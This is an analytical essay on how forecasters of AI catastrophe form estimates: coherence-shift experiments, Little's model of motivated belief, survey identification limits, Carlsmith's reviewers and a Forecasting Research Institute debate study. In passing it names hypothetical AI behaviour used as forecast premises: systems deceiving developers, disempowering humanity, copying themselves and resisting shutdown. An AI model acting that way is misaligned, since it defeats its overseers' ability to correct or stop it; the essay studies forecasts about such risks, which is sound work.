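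### Larger samples and other decisions

Later studies used more people and different topics. Read, Snow and Simon (2003), in *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, asked 183 people whether to buy an engagement gift for a couple who might break up, and 334 people whether a man was guilty of murder. Participants rated the facts of each case and also general beliefs, such as whether eyewitnesses are usually right about people they have seen once or twice before. These ratings could show whether a verdict changes beliefs that aren't specific to the case.

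The table shows how much of the variation in people's rating changes was associated with their verdict or, in one row, with the description of Smith. The percentages are partial eta squared, calculated from the F statistics in the papers.

| Experiment | People analyzed | What divided them | Ratings that shifted | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holyoak and Simon, first | 48 | Their own verdict | Six arguments | 45% |
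| Holyoak and Simon, second, with a week between ratings | 19 | Their own verdict | Five arguments | 31% |
| Holyoak and Simon, third | 64 | Smith's character, assigned at random | Four arguments other than motive | 21% |
| Read and colleagues, couple | 182 | Their own decision | Facts | 10% |
| Read and colleagues, murder | 334 | Their own verdict | Facts | 38% |
| Read and colleagues, murder | 334 | Their own verdict | General beliefs | 15% |

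General beliefs did not shift in the story about the couple. The 21% figure is the best guide to cause and effect, because the other figures mix the influence of arguments on verdicts with the reverse.

Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, changed how many people chose each verdict by altering either the strength of the evidence or the standard of proof, but the pattern of shifts stayed the same. When participants changed their preferred verdict, their view of the facts changed to match. This would be expected if people adjust their view of the facts to fit whichever conclusion they currently favor, although new doubts about the facts could also make someone switch. The effect also appears outside legal judgments. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, found that people choosing between two snacks changed their ratings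 in ways that favored the one they picked.

Specialists may behave differently. In *It Must Have Been Him*, a dissertation on legal decisions, Carbone (2015) found clear shifts among 306 mock jurors, even with the order of the evidence randomized, but none among public defenders. AI forecasters are often specialists too, so the result for public defenders deserves some weight. But public defenders are an unusual comparison because their job is to argue for one side.

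### Why people don't notice the change

Holyoak and Simon also asked students to recall their original ratings. In the third experiment, about half an hour after the first ratings, students who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −0.81, when it was actually −0.34. Those who had decided for Quest remembered 0.16 instead of −0.10. Both groups remembered their original ratings as closer to their final ones than they had been. Carbone's mock jurors were also unaware of how their views of the evidence had changed.

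A forecaster's account of how she reached her estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether the premises or the estimate came first. Robins recalled that his three considerations had produced his intuition of about 3%, but he could be sincere and still be wrong. A record from before the calculation would be much more useful than his memory.

### Trading plausibility for a welcome belief

Constraint satisfaction explains how a conclusion could affect its premises, but it doesn't give a simple rule for which premises should change most. A model by Andrew Little, a political scientist, comes closer. Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), supposes that people want their beliefs to be accurate but also want to reach particular conclusions. A person chooses the set of beliefs θ that makes the following sum as large as possible:

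log f(θ | s) + v(θ)

Here s is the evidence she has seen, and f(θ | s) is how plausible that set of beliefs is given s, according to Bayes' rule. The value she places on holding those beliefs is v(θ). She would choose the most plausible set if v were constant, and the set she valued most if she cared only about v. Little doesn't suppose that people do this calculation consciously.

A core belief is one that affects v, so the person cares what she concludes about it. An auxiliary belief does not affect v, but it may still change because it is connected to a core belief. In Little's example, a newspaper reports that a politician has abused her office. A reader who admires her wants to keep believing that she does a good job. He has no feelings about the newspaper, but her innocence is more plausible if the newspaper is biased, so he concludes that it is.

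For beliefs whose uncertainty follows a bell curve, Little derives the size of the change:

change in auxiliary belief = change in core belief × Cov(core, auxiliary) / Var(core)

The covariance measures how closely the two beliefs are connected given the evidence, and the variance measures how uncertain the core belief is. An auxiliary belief with no connection to the core belief doesn't change.

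A distorted premise therefore need not have caused the distorted conclusion. In the model, the reader misjudges the newspaper because he wants to admire the politician. Correcting that mistake might not change what he wants, much as Bruno might respond to a refuted premise by changing a different one.

### Why vague premises should move most

The model extends naturally to a chain of probabilities, though Little doesn't apply it to one. Suppose the core belief is the implied estimate, and the person cares about the premises only because they affect it. Logarithms turn the product of the premises' probabilities into a sum. If xᵢ is the natural logarithm of premise i's probability, the logarithm of the implied estimate is x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.

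Let mᵢ be the value of xᵢ she would choose if she cared only about accuracy, and let σᵢ be the standard deviation of her uncertainty about it. If the uncertainties are independent and bell-shaped, she chooses the x values that maximize

−Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + v(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

The first term is the cost in plausibility of moving each premise away from her honest guess. Setting the derivative for each premise to zero gives

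xᵢ − mᵢ = v′ × σᵢ²

The slope v′ is how strongly the wish pulls on the total. It is the same for every premise because each contributes to the sum in the same way. So each premise's logarithm moves in proportion to its variance, and premise i absorbs this share of the total change:

σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

Suppose someone assigns three premises probabilities of 90%, 60% and 40%, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in log probability. Her first estimate is fairly precise, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 81% to 99%. The third is vague, with a range of about 22% to 73%. She feels the overall estimate implied by the premises should be half as large.

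| Premise | Honest guess | Standard deviation of its logarithm | Share of the change | Multiplied by | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 | 2% | 0.99 | 89% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.3 | 20% | 0.87 | 52% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.6 | 78% | 0.58 | 23% |
| Implied estimate | 21.6% | | 100% | 0.50 | 10.8% |

The third premise's standard deviation is six times the first's. Each premise's share of the change is proportional to the square of its standard deviation, so the third premise changes 36 times as much as the first. She can lower her probability for the third premise from 40% to 23% without finding the new figure very implausible. To halve the implied estimate by changing the first premise alone, she would have to lower it from 90% to 45%.

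The extension also implies that better evidence about a vague premise limits how far a wish can move the conclusion. If research reduced the third standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.3 without changing the 40%, an equally strong wish would lower the implied estimate only to about 16%.

The bell-curve approximation works badly for premises close to 100%. Carlsmith's sixth premise, at 95%, has almost no room to rise, so someone who wanted a higher total would have to raise other premises. If a forecaster thinks that being wrong about one premise would make her wrong about another in the same direction, the two are not independent and her estimates of them will tend to move together.

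### The same changes in a Bayesian forecaster

Someone who doesn't wish for any particular conclusion could revise the premises in the same way. Suppose a forecaster learns that a well-informed panel reached a much lower overall estimate for the same question, but not how it judged each premise. To update, she replaces v in the formula with the logarithm of the likelihood, which measures how well each possible total fits the panel's answer. The rest of the derivation is unchanged, so each premise accounts for the same share of the revision.

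The pattern can therefore suggest backward inference, but it can't show that the inference is irrational.

In the earlier examples, evidence against a catastrophe lowered the later premises most. This rule is consistent with them because it applies to evidence about what a careful person would estimate, not about whether a catastrophe would happen. With such evidence, how much each number changes depends on how unsure the forecaster is of it. Bruno could therefore reasonably change only his third and fifth premises if he took his colleagues' 5% as a better answer to the same six questions, and had been equally unsure of his numbers for those two and nearly certain of the rest. He would need to have recorded that uncertainty before he saw the conflict, since afterward he could easily decide that he had never been sure about the premises he changed.

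A forecaster who reasons forward from premises to conclusion can also revise her vaguest premises most. If she reads equally good new evidence about all three premises, she should usually revise the third more than the first, because she knew less about it to begin with. The pattern is evidence of whether she reasoned forward or backward only when something has changed her conclusion and she has received no news about the premises themselves.

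### Coherence without a motive

The Quest experiments fit Little's model poorly in one respect. The students had never heard of Quest or Smith and had no obvious reason to want either to win. The shifts that appeared when students were only memorizing the case are even harder to explain as the result of wanting a particular verdict. If coherence shifts can occur without a motive, finding them in someone forecasting AI catastrophe would not show that her reasoning was motivated.

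*Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* (Simon and Read, 2023) describes the search for coherence as a value-neutral process that usually serves people well because it turns conflicting cues into a usable judgment. It produces bias when the network contains something that shouldn't be there or gives something too much weight. A wish can have this effect, but so can a stereotype or a passing mood, so motivated reasoning is one case among many.

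Hoping to make some participants think harder, Read and colleagues told them that their judgment of the couple would measure their social intelligence, and the shifts were just as large. Carbone asked some mock jurors to justify their decisions and others to play devil's advocate, and neither instruction reduced the shifts. By contrast, Bolsen's participants stopped following their party's endorsement when they expected to have to justify their position. Accountability may discourage people from siding with their group without stopping them from adjusting their view of the evidence to fit whatever conclusion they are forming. This is only a possibility, because the tasks were very different.

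Motives can still start a shift. Earlier experiments had measured only "cold" judgments, such as interpretations of facts, so Simon, Stenstrom and Read (2015), in *The Coherence Effect*, also measured "hot" reactions, including liking, anger and hopes about the outcome. In separate studies they manipulated the facts, participants' emotions toward a person in the case, and which outcome participants wanted. Each time, the effects spread to the other kinds of judgment. Influence can therefore run in both directions between what someone wants and how she sees the facts. If an engineer is enthusiastic about AI and thinks it is safe, her enthusiasm may have led her to think so, or she may have become enthusiastic because she thought it was safe.

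The result can be irrational even without a motive. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) argues that a preference for coherence leads people to give evidence a weight unrelated to the truth. It illustrates this with a simulation in which a person's existing beliefs inflate the strength of evidence. The order of the evidence can then change the conclusion. A forecaster who is undecided between safety and catastrophe might read evidence favoring safety by 2 to 1, then equally strong evidence for catastrophe. She should end at 50%. If her new leaning makes her treat the second piece as only 1.5 to 1, she ends with 57% on safety. In the opposite order, the same bias would leave her with 57% on catastrophe.

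Simon and Read go too far when they include among the norms of good reasoning that it should run only from premises to conclusions. By that standard, Farah was biased when she lowered the probabilities of her premises on the word of a reliable forecaster. Whether reasoning backward is justified depends on whether the conclusion has support independent of the premises. In the simulation of the Quest case, almost none of the final confidence had such support. It began with a mild opinion about regulation and grew as the verdict and the arguments reinforced each other.

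The objection is therefore right that a coherence shift doesn't prove a motive, but it leaves open whether the conclusion changed the premises, because that can happen whether or not the person wants the conclusion to be true. Little's v could also represent a pull other than a wish for good news, since he suggests that the same approach could describe someone who simply dislikes changing her mind. Bruno might want AI to be safe, or he might have said 5% for so long that other numbers look wrong to him. If the pull on his estimate were equally strong in both cases, he would change his premises in the same way.

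## Why a single survey cannot show which belief came first

Suppose a researcher asks several thousand people how hard alignment will be, how badly society will respond to advanced AI, and how likely a catastrophe is. People who give an alarming answer to one question will probably give alarming answers to the others. This pattern can't show whether the premises shaped the estimate or the estimate shaped the premises. People like Farah, who reason forward, could give exactly the same pattern of answers as people like Bruno, who reason backward, or people like Dina, whose temperament affects each answer separately.

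### Three causal diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to its effects. In forward inference, an arrow runs from each of the two premises to the bottom-line estimate. The premises are usually linked too, since people may have learned about both from the same books or friends. In backward inference, the arrows run from the estimate to each premise. If a hidden disposition such as pessimism explains the answers, arrows run from it to all three, and no arrow connects one answer to another.

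Suppose the survey finds a correlation of 0.64 between the two premises and a correlation of 0.72 between each premise and the bottom-line estimate. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) To check whether a diagram predicts these numbers, we measure every answer in standard deviations above or below the average. The strength of an arrow is how many standard deviations the effect moves, on average, when the cause moves by one. If a single chain of arrows or a single common cause connects two variables, their correlation is the product of the strengths of the arrows connecting them.

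**Disposition.** Let pessimism affect each premise with a strength of 0.8 and the estimate with a strength of 0.9. Psychologists call these strengths loadings.

- Premise with premise: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- Premise with estimate: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

Suppose people reason backward, so that each person's underlying estimate affects each premise with a strength of 0.8. The premises again have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other. Each premise would have a correlation of 0.8 with the underlying estimate, which is too high. But the researcher sees only the figure people write down, and someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely might write 3% on Monday and 8% on Thursday. The reliability of an answer is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people. If the written estimate has a reliability of 0.81, its correlation with the underlying estimate is √0.81 = 0.9.

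- Premise with premise: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
- Premise with written estimate: 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

**Forward inference.** Suppose the two premises have a correlation of 0.64 before anyone thinks about the conclusion, and each affects the estimate with the same weight, w. Each premise is connected to the estimate directly, by w, and indirectly through its correlation with the other premise, by 0.64w. The total must equal 0.72, so w is 0.72 / 1.64, or about 0.44.

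- Premise with premise: 0.64, from whatever linked them beforehand
- Premise with estimate: 0.44 + 0.64 × 0.44 = 0.72

In this version, the two premises explain about 63% of the variation in the estimates, and the rest comes from other considerations or chance. People who simply multiplied two equally variable premises would produce a higher correlation between each premise and the estimate, about 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But that correlation could fall to 0.72 if the figures they wrote down for the product had a reliability of only 0.63.

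The calculations are the same for a disposition and for backward inference because in both cases a single hidden cause affects everything the researcher can see. For a disposition, that cause is pessimism, and for backward inference it is the person's underlying estimate. Under backward inference, the squared correlation between the underlying estimate and the written one is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64 = 0.81. That number could be the reliability of the written estimate or the square of its loading on pessimism, and the three answers fit both readings equally well.

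### A disposition that sets the conclusion first

A disposition and backward inference can also operate together. Pessimism might lead someone to conclude that AI will probably end badly, and she might then judge the premises to fit that conclusion. She has the trait that the disposition account describes, but she reasons backward as much as Bruno does. Finding that pessimists give higher estimates therefore doesn't rule out backward inference.

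A personality questionnaire would be of limited help. *A Survey on Causal Discovery Methods for I.I.D. and Time Series Data* (2023) explains that a chain, where one variable affects a second, which affects a third, implies the same independencies as a fork, where the middle variable affects the other two. In the chain, pessimism raises someone's estimate of AI risk, which raises the probabilities she gives the premises. In the fork, a high estimate raises those probabilities and also makes her more pessimistic in general. The fork is plausible, since someone who expects humanity to die out soon has a reason to be gloomy about other things.

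In principle, the questionnaire could show whether pessimism also affects the premises directly, not just through the estimate. Suppose it doesn't, and pessimism affects the estimate with a strength of 0.5. Pessimism will then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 with each premise, but the correlation will vanish among people with the same underlying estimate. However, the researcher can only compare people who wrote down the same estimate, and if their answers are imprecise, some correlation can remain even when pessimism has no direct effect.

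### How measurement error can mislead

If people's written estimates were perfectly reliable and the premises were connected only through the estimate, backward inference would make a clear prediction. The premises would be uncorrelated among people who gave the same estimate. The usual way to check is to calculate a partial correlation, which removes the part of a correlation that a third variable can account for. In the example it is

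(0.64 − 0.72 × 0.72) / (1 − 0.72 × 0.72) ≈ 0.25

Backward inference with a reliability of 0.81 produced these numbers. People who all wrote 5% still differ in what they believe, and those differences affect both premises. A researcher who treated the written estimates as exact would therefore conclude that something besides the estimate connects the premises, and might wrongly reject backward inference.

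The same error can make a disposition look more important than it is. If pessimism affects the premises only through the estimate, its partial correlation with each premise should be zero. But if the written estimate has a reliability of 0.81, the partial correlation is about 0.12, which a large survey would easily detect. The researcher could then report that pessimism affects the premises directly when it doesn't.

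Asking for the estimate again two weeks later would help test the backward account. If the two sets of answers have a correlation of about 0.81, the estimate is as reliable as the account needs it to be. If the correlation is 0.95, the simple version of the account no longer fits, because it predicts a correlation of 0.78 between each premise and the written estimate instead of 0.72. But the account can still match the original numbers if the parts of the premises that the estimate doesn't explain have a correlation of about 0.21 with each other. Some people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100% whatever the question, and this habit alone could produce a correlation of that size.

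Repeating a question makes people who remember their earlier answers seem more reliable than they are, and people who have changed their minds seem less reliable. Asking for the estimate in several formats, such as a percentage, odds and a choice between bets, would reduce the problem. A good measure of reliability could rule out some versions of each account, but it would still not show which belief came first.

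### Why a larger survey would not settle it

Surveying more people would make the three correlations more precise, but it would not reveal the right diagram, because all the accounts predict the same correlations. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) makes the general point that even infinitely many observations could not identify the correct diagram within a Markov equivalence class, a group of diagrams that imply the same conditional independencies.

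*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a graphical test for whether two diagrams are equivalent, and extends it to diagrams with unobservable variables. If all variables are observable, two diagrams are equivalent when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable that two otherwise unconnected variables both affect. If the premises had no link with each other, the estimate would be a collider under forward inference, and the premises would be uncorrelated. Their correlation of 0.64 rules that out. With a link between the premises, every pair of variables is connected, so there is no independence left to test.

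A correlation between the premises below 0.72 × 0.72, or about 0.52, would be more informative, because no single hidden cause could then explain the data by itself. That would rule out both a single disposition and the simplest kind of backward inference. It still wouldn't establish forward inference, because Bruno offsets a rise in one premise by lowering another. Among people who share an estimate of 5% but divide it differently among the premises, those who rate one premise higher will tend to rate another lower. This lowers the correlation between premises even though everyone reasons backward.

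Asking about more premises has a similar limit. Six premises and an estimate give 21 correlations to explain. A single-disposition model has only seven loadings to fit them, so it can fail. A simple backward-inference model has six strengths and one reliability, and it fails on exactly the same data. In a forward-inference model, the 15 correlations among the premises can take whatever values the survey finds, and six weights can match the other six correlations. This model therefore fits any data, so a good fit is no evidence for it.

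Yes-or-no questions are no easier to interpret. *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015) proves that for any model in which one of two such answers affects the other, some model with only a common cause produces the same data. This is because, if Bruno's belief that catastrophe is unlikely led him to say that alignment is easy, whatever produced that belief could have produced both answers directly.

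*Three representations of the Ising model* (Kruis and Maris, 2016) extends the problem to larger sets of yes-or-no answers. It shows that a model with hidden common causes is mathematically equivalent to one in which the answers influence each other, much like the networks that Holyoak and Simon used for the Quest case. A third equivalent model involves selection. Suppose people with uniformly alarming or uniformly reassuring views on AI are more likely to answer a survey than people with mixed views. The premises will then be correlated among respondents, even if unrelated in the general public. Surveys of people who already write about AI risk are especially open to this explanation.

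Some statistical methods infer the direction of causation from the shape of the random variation in each answer. The standard versions assume that no hidden variable affects more than one answer, so they rule out cases like Dina's by assumption.

### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

These problems appear in a public set of forecasts. Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review a draft of Carlsmith's report, and he collected their answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares the overall probability each person gave with the product of their probabilities for the premises. It also includes their answers for the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build, and the fifth, that misaligned systems will permanently disempower humanity.

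| Person | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Product of premises | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | — | — | 77% (three premises) | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 95% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 75% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 50% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 70% | 64% | 9% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 50% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 80% | 90% | 2.3% | 2% |
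| Wallace | 30% | 75% | 1.7% (five premises) | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 20% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 30% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | — | far below 1% | too few exact answers | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Nearly every reviewer's overall probability equals the product of their six premise probabilities, apart from rounding. The questionnaire's design explains this match better than forward inference does. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions* asked for the probability of each premise in turn, then displayed Carlsmith's six figures and his total of about 5%, and only then asked for an overall probability. Because it limited that last question to scenarios in which all six premises are true, the only coherent answer was the product.

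Agreement therefore shows only that someone multiplied the probabilities. Farah and Bruno would both do that. Dina might do it too because the form seemed to call for it, while still believing something else. The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's report, with its 5% estimate, before filling in the form, so any of them could have compared their total with his and reconsidered a premise.

A stated overall figure may be a poor guide to a person's bottom-line estimate, as Ben Garfinkel's case shows. On the form, he wrote "My answers imply a probability of .4%." In a later comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he said the small number had surprised him a little and he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent. He thought splitting the argument into so many premises might have biased the result downward.

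If Garfinkel had chosen the probabilities of his premises to match his prior expectation, they should have multiplied to about 2%. His surprise at getting 0.4% is some evidence that he didn't, although that evidence rests on his memory. It doesn't show that he reasoned forward from his premises to a conclusion, because he never said that he adopted 0.4% as his considered view. The table lists this implied estimate under the heading for an overall estimate, though the two may have differed by a factor of five.

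### The one large gap

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, is the clear exception. The probabilities he gave the premises multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. A skeptic might say that he had already settled on a high number and that the premises didn't support it.

There are innocent explanations for such a gap. Kokotajlo said his real view was more pessimistic than the product because of the multiple-stage fallacy. In his review, he also argued for giving at least some weight to other pessimists. Scenarios outside the six premises could also widen the gap. Eli Lifland gave 30% for the six premises together, but 35–40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI. If the table had listed only his broader figure, he would have looked like a second exception.

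In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares assigned 85%, 95% and 95% to the three premises in a version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was slightly low, because of both the fallacy and scenarios outside the premises.

A gap between the product of someone's premises and their direct estimate is also weak evidence of backward inference because someone who fully adjusted the premises to fit the conclusion would have no gap. Kokotajlo could have reached 65% by raising each of his first four premises by about a tenth of its value, to 85%, 99%, 83% and 99%, but he left them unchanged. One would expect this from a person who trusts his premises individually but not their product, but also from Dina. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters whether their products differed from their direct estimates,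 a question missing from the original form.

### What the correlation between two premises shows

Eleven people, including Carlsmith, gave exact figures for both alignment difficulty and disempowerment. The correlation between the two sets of figures is about 0.81. It falls to about 0.70 without the philosopher David Thorstad, whose answers were both below 1%.

Each account can easily explain the correlation. A general pessimist might expect alignment to be hard and humanity to fail at correcting its mistakes. Someone who started with a high overall estimate could raise the probabilities they assign to both premises to support it. If either the pessimism or the initial estimate affected both premises equally, its effect on each would need a strength of about 0.9 to produce the full correlation.

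Reasoning forward from the premises can also produce the correlation, because the premises have reasons in common. The questionnaire lists deception by AI systems as a problem for both alignment and correction. Someone who expects AI systems to deceive their developers therefore has a good reason to give both premises high probabilities before multiplying them.

The reviewers' overall figures can't provide the missing correlations between premises and conclusion. Most of these figures equal the product of the reviewer's premise estimates, so a correlation between a premise and the overall figure would partly reflect that multiplication. The three-account example requires an overall estimate that people give directly, preferably before they multiply any probabilities.

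Eleven people are also far too few to establish the size of the correlation. If they were a random sample from a larger group of reviewers, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.41 to 0.95, or 0.13 to 0.92 without Thorstad. These rough intervals are probably too narrow because the sample was not random and the answers were not independent.

Respondents' answers can depend on each other. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) accepted Carlsmith's probabilities for the second, third and fourth premises and changed the other three. His 40% for alignment difficulty is therefore not a separate judgment, unlike his 20% for disempowerment. Counting Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner as two independent observations overstates how much information the table contains.

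Aschenbrenner also changed what the later premises meant. For disempowerment, he mostly counted only catastrophic outcomes, then gave a 50% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. To the extent that his earlier answer already excluded milder outcomes, he excluded them twice. With a sixth premise close to 100%, his overall estimate would have been about 1% instead of 0.5%. Garfinkel had trouble separating the fourth premise from the fifth and would have preferred to estimate disempowerment directly. Such differences add measurement error and can push estimates for neighboring premises in opposite directions.

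The correlation of 0.81 is also the highest of the ten among the first five premises. The others range from −0.42, between timelines and incentives, to 0.63. If one strong trait or conclusion were raising people's estimates for every premise, all ten correlations should be positive. But with only 11 people, a correlation of −0.42 is compatible with no relationship or even a weak positive one. A shared cause could also act mainly on estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment, which are easier to shift because those premises are vaguer than the one about incentives.

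### What would break the tie

The accounts make different predictions when someone intervenes to change an answer. As *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* explains, diagrams that fit the same observations can imply different results from an intervention. In the numerical example, suppose an experimenter raises everyone's underlying estimate by one standard deviation without giving any evidence about whether a catastrophe will happen. Each premise should rise by 0.8 standard deviations under backward inference and stay the same under the other two accounts. If the experimenter instead raises one premise and holds the other fixed, the estimate should rise by 0.44 under forward inference and stay the same under the others.

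A record of the order in which beliefs changed could also help, even without an experiment. If Bruno's estimate had fallen from 16% to 5% in March, and he had lowered his probabilities for the third and fifth premises in April with no news about either, forward inference would explain the changes poorly. A disposition could still explain them if his outlook had changed in March and affected his answers at different speeds. The record would therefore need to include his general outlook, and he would have to write down each answer at the time rather than rely on memory.

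## What studies of AI forecasters show so far

Researchers have mostly studied AI forecasters to learn why they disagree, not whether they reason forward or backward. But some of these studies include estimates from before and after weeks of argument, surprising AI progress or a persuasive talk, which a single survey lacks.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 were "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other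 group and tried to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so losing control to AI didn't count by itself.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Mean at the start | Mean at the end |
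|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Excluding one who corrected a typo, five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. Six concerned participants lowered theirs and none raised them, but the debate accounted for only some of this. Three of the six said governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected. One of these three had dropped from 60% to 30%, and attributed part of the change to a numbered point in an earlier argument: whether people could coordinate to slow down research.

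This looks like forward inference, because news changed a premise about society's response and the estimate then changed. People often misdescribe their own reasoning, but the participants described theirs within weeks of the change, so their accounts deserve more trust than Robins's later recollection of where his 3% came from.

The groups' failure to converge is harder to interpret. Each group could summarize the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. Bruno could understand an argument and keep his 5%, but so could Farah if she had heard it before or found it weak. The Institute also chose participants because their bottom-line estimates were far apart, and people with such firm views can't tell us much about how someone forms a first estimate.

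The lack of convergence led Rosenberg and colleagues to ask how much people's beliefs come from explicit arguments, from worldviews that are hard to articulate, or from "other, potentially non-epistemic factors". They cite research on motivated reasoning but did not test for it.

The Institute also found a difference between the groups that doesn't imply a hidden motive. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. A skeptic could find every step plausible and still expect a long argument to contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Her direct estimate would then be lower than the product of the probabilities she gives the premises. Nobody can check this by multiplying the participants' answers along a chain, because the Institute didn't ask for probabilities conditional on several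 events at once.

The two groups also broke the problem into steps differently, each listing the requirements for the outcome it thought unlikely. Skeptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants said that many things would have to go right for it to survive. As in Harms's parody, listing requirements this way tends to make the outcome look even less likely. People might do this to defend a number they already hold. But the groups also started from different assumptions. Skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven others extinct.

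### Where the groups agreed

Skeptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Disagreement about this version of the timelines premise therefore can't explain why the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe was more than 150 times the skeptics' estimate.

The Institute also asked a vaguer question about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. We would expect someone fitting premises to a conclusion to change the vague ones most, so this gap is compatible with backward inference. But some skeptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do great harm. Anyone who believes that could reasonably expect a long delay between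 highly intelligent software and the end of human control.

The groups also gave similar answers about the next thousand years. The median probability of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being, was 40% in the concerned group and 30% in the skeptical group. If the concerned group were simply more pessimistic, the gap should have remained large. This is evidence against the simplest version of the disposition account, in which people like Dina give answers that reflect their general outlook. A more specific disposition, such as expecting change to be slow, could still explain why the gap was large for 2100 and small for the next thousand years. People may also give moderate answers about the distant future because they have so little evidence, which would narrow the gap whatever their outlook.

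### How much one answer would change an estimate

Much of the project involved looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of catastrophe. For each candidate crux, participants estimated how likely a particular event was by 2030 and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. They could do this because the probabilities of catastrophe with and without the event, weighted by how likely each case is, must average to the participant's current estimate.

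They give the example of Alice, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 15.7%. The researchers' "value of information" measures how much learning the answer would change her belief on average, using logarithms so that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. One way to calculate it is to start with her uncertainty about catastrophe:

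H(p) = −p log₁₀ p − (1 − p) log₁₀(1 − p)

This is 0 when p is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. The value of information is her current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty she expects to have after learning the answer.

- Uncertainty now, at 20%: 0.2173
- Uncertainty after a yes, at 28%: 0.2575
- Uncertainty after a no, at 15.7%: 0.1888
- Average afterward: 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1888 = 0.2128
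- Value of information: 0.2173 − 0.2128 = 0.0045

Alice's uncertainty about whether there would be a catastrophe is 0.2173, and learning the answer about AI copying itself would reduce it by about 2% on average. The best question would reduce uncertainty by an average of about 5% for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median skeptic.

A related measure, the value of discrimination, is how much closer the answer to a question would be expected to bring two people's estimates. One of the best questions by this measure was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In the median pairing of a skeptic with a concerned participant, the answer would be expected to shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Such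 a finding would raise the skeptics' median estimate tenfold, to 1%, but they gave the finding itself only a 1% chance.

Skeptics expect new information to change their forecasts only slightly, partly because those forecasts start so low. A coherent forecaster who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to ever raising that estimate to 1%, so a low value of information doesn't mean that a skeptic's mind is closed.

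Value of information also can't show which belief came first, because it is symmetrical. Alice expects to learn exactly as much about catastrophe from the answer to the shutdown question as she would expect to learn about the shutdown question from knowing whether there will be a catastrophe. A high value shows that she links the two beliefs, which she would do whether she reasoned forward or backward.

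Someone's conclusion may even influence how they interpret a premise. Rosenberg and colleagues credit Alex Lawsen with suggesting that worried participants, asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down, may imagine it defying powerful governments. Participants who think dangerous AI is unlikely may imagine something harmless that only technically meets the definition. Both interpretations would be reasonable given the participants' other beliefs, but their answers would then partly depend on the estimate the question is supposed to inform.

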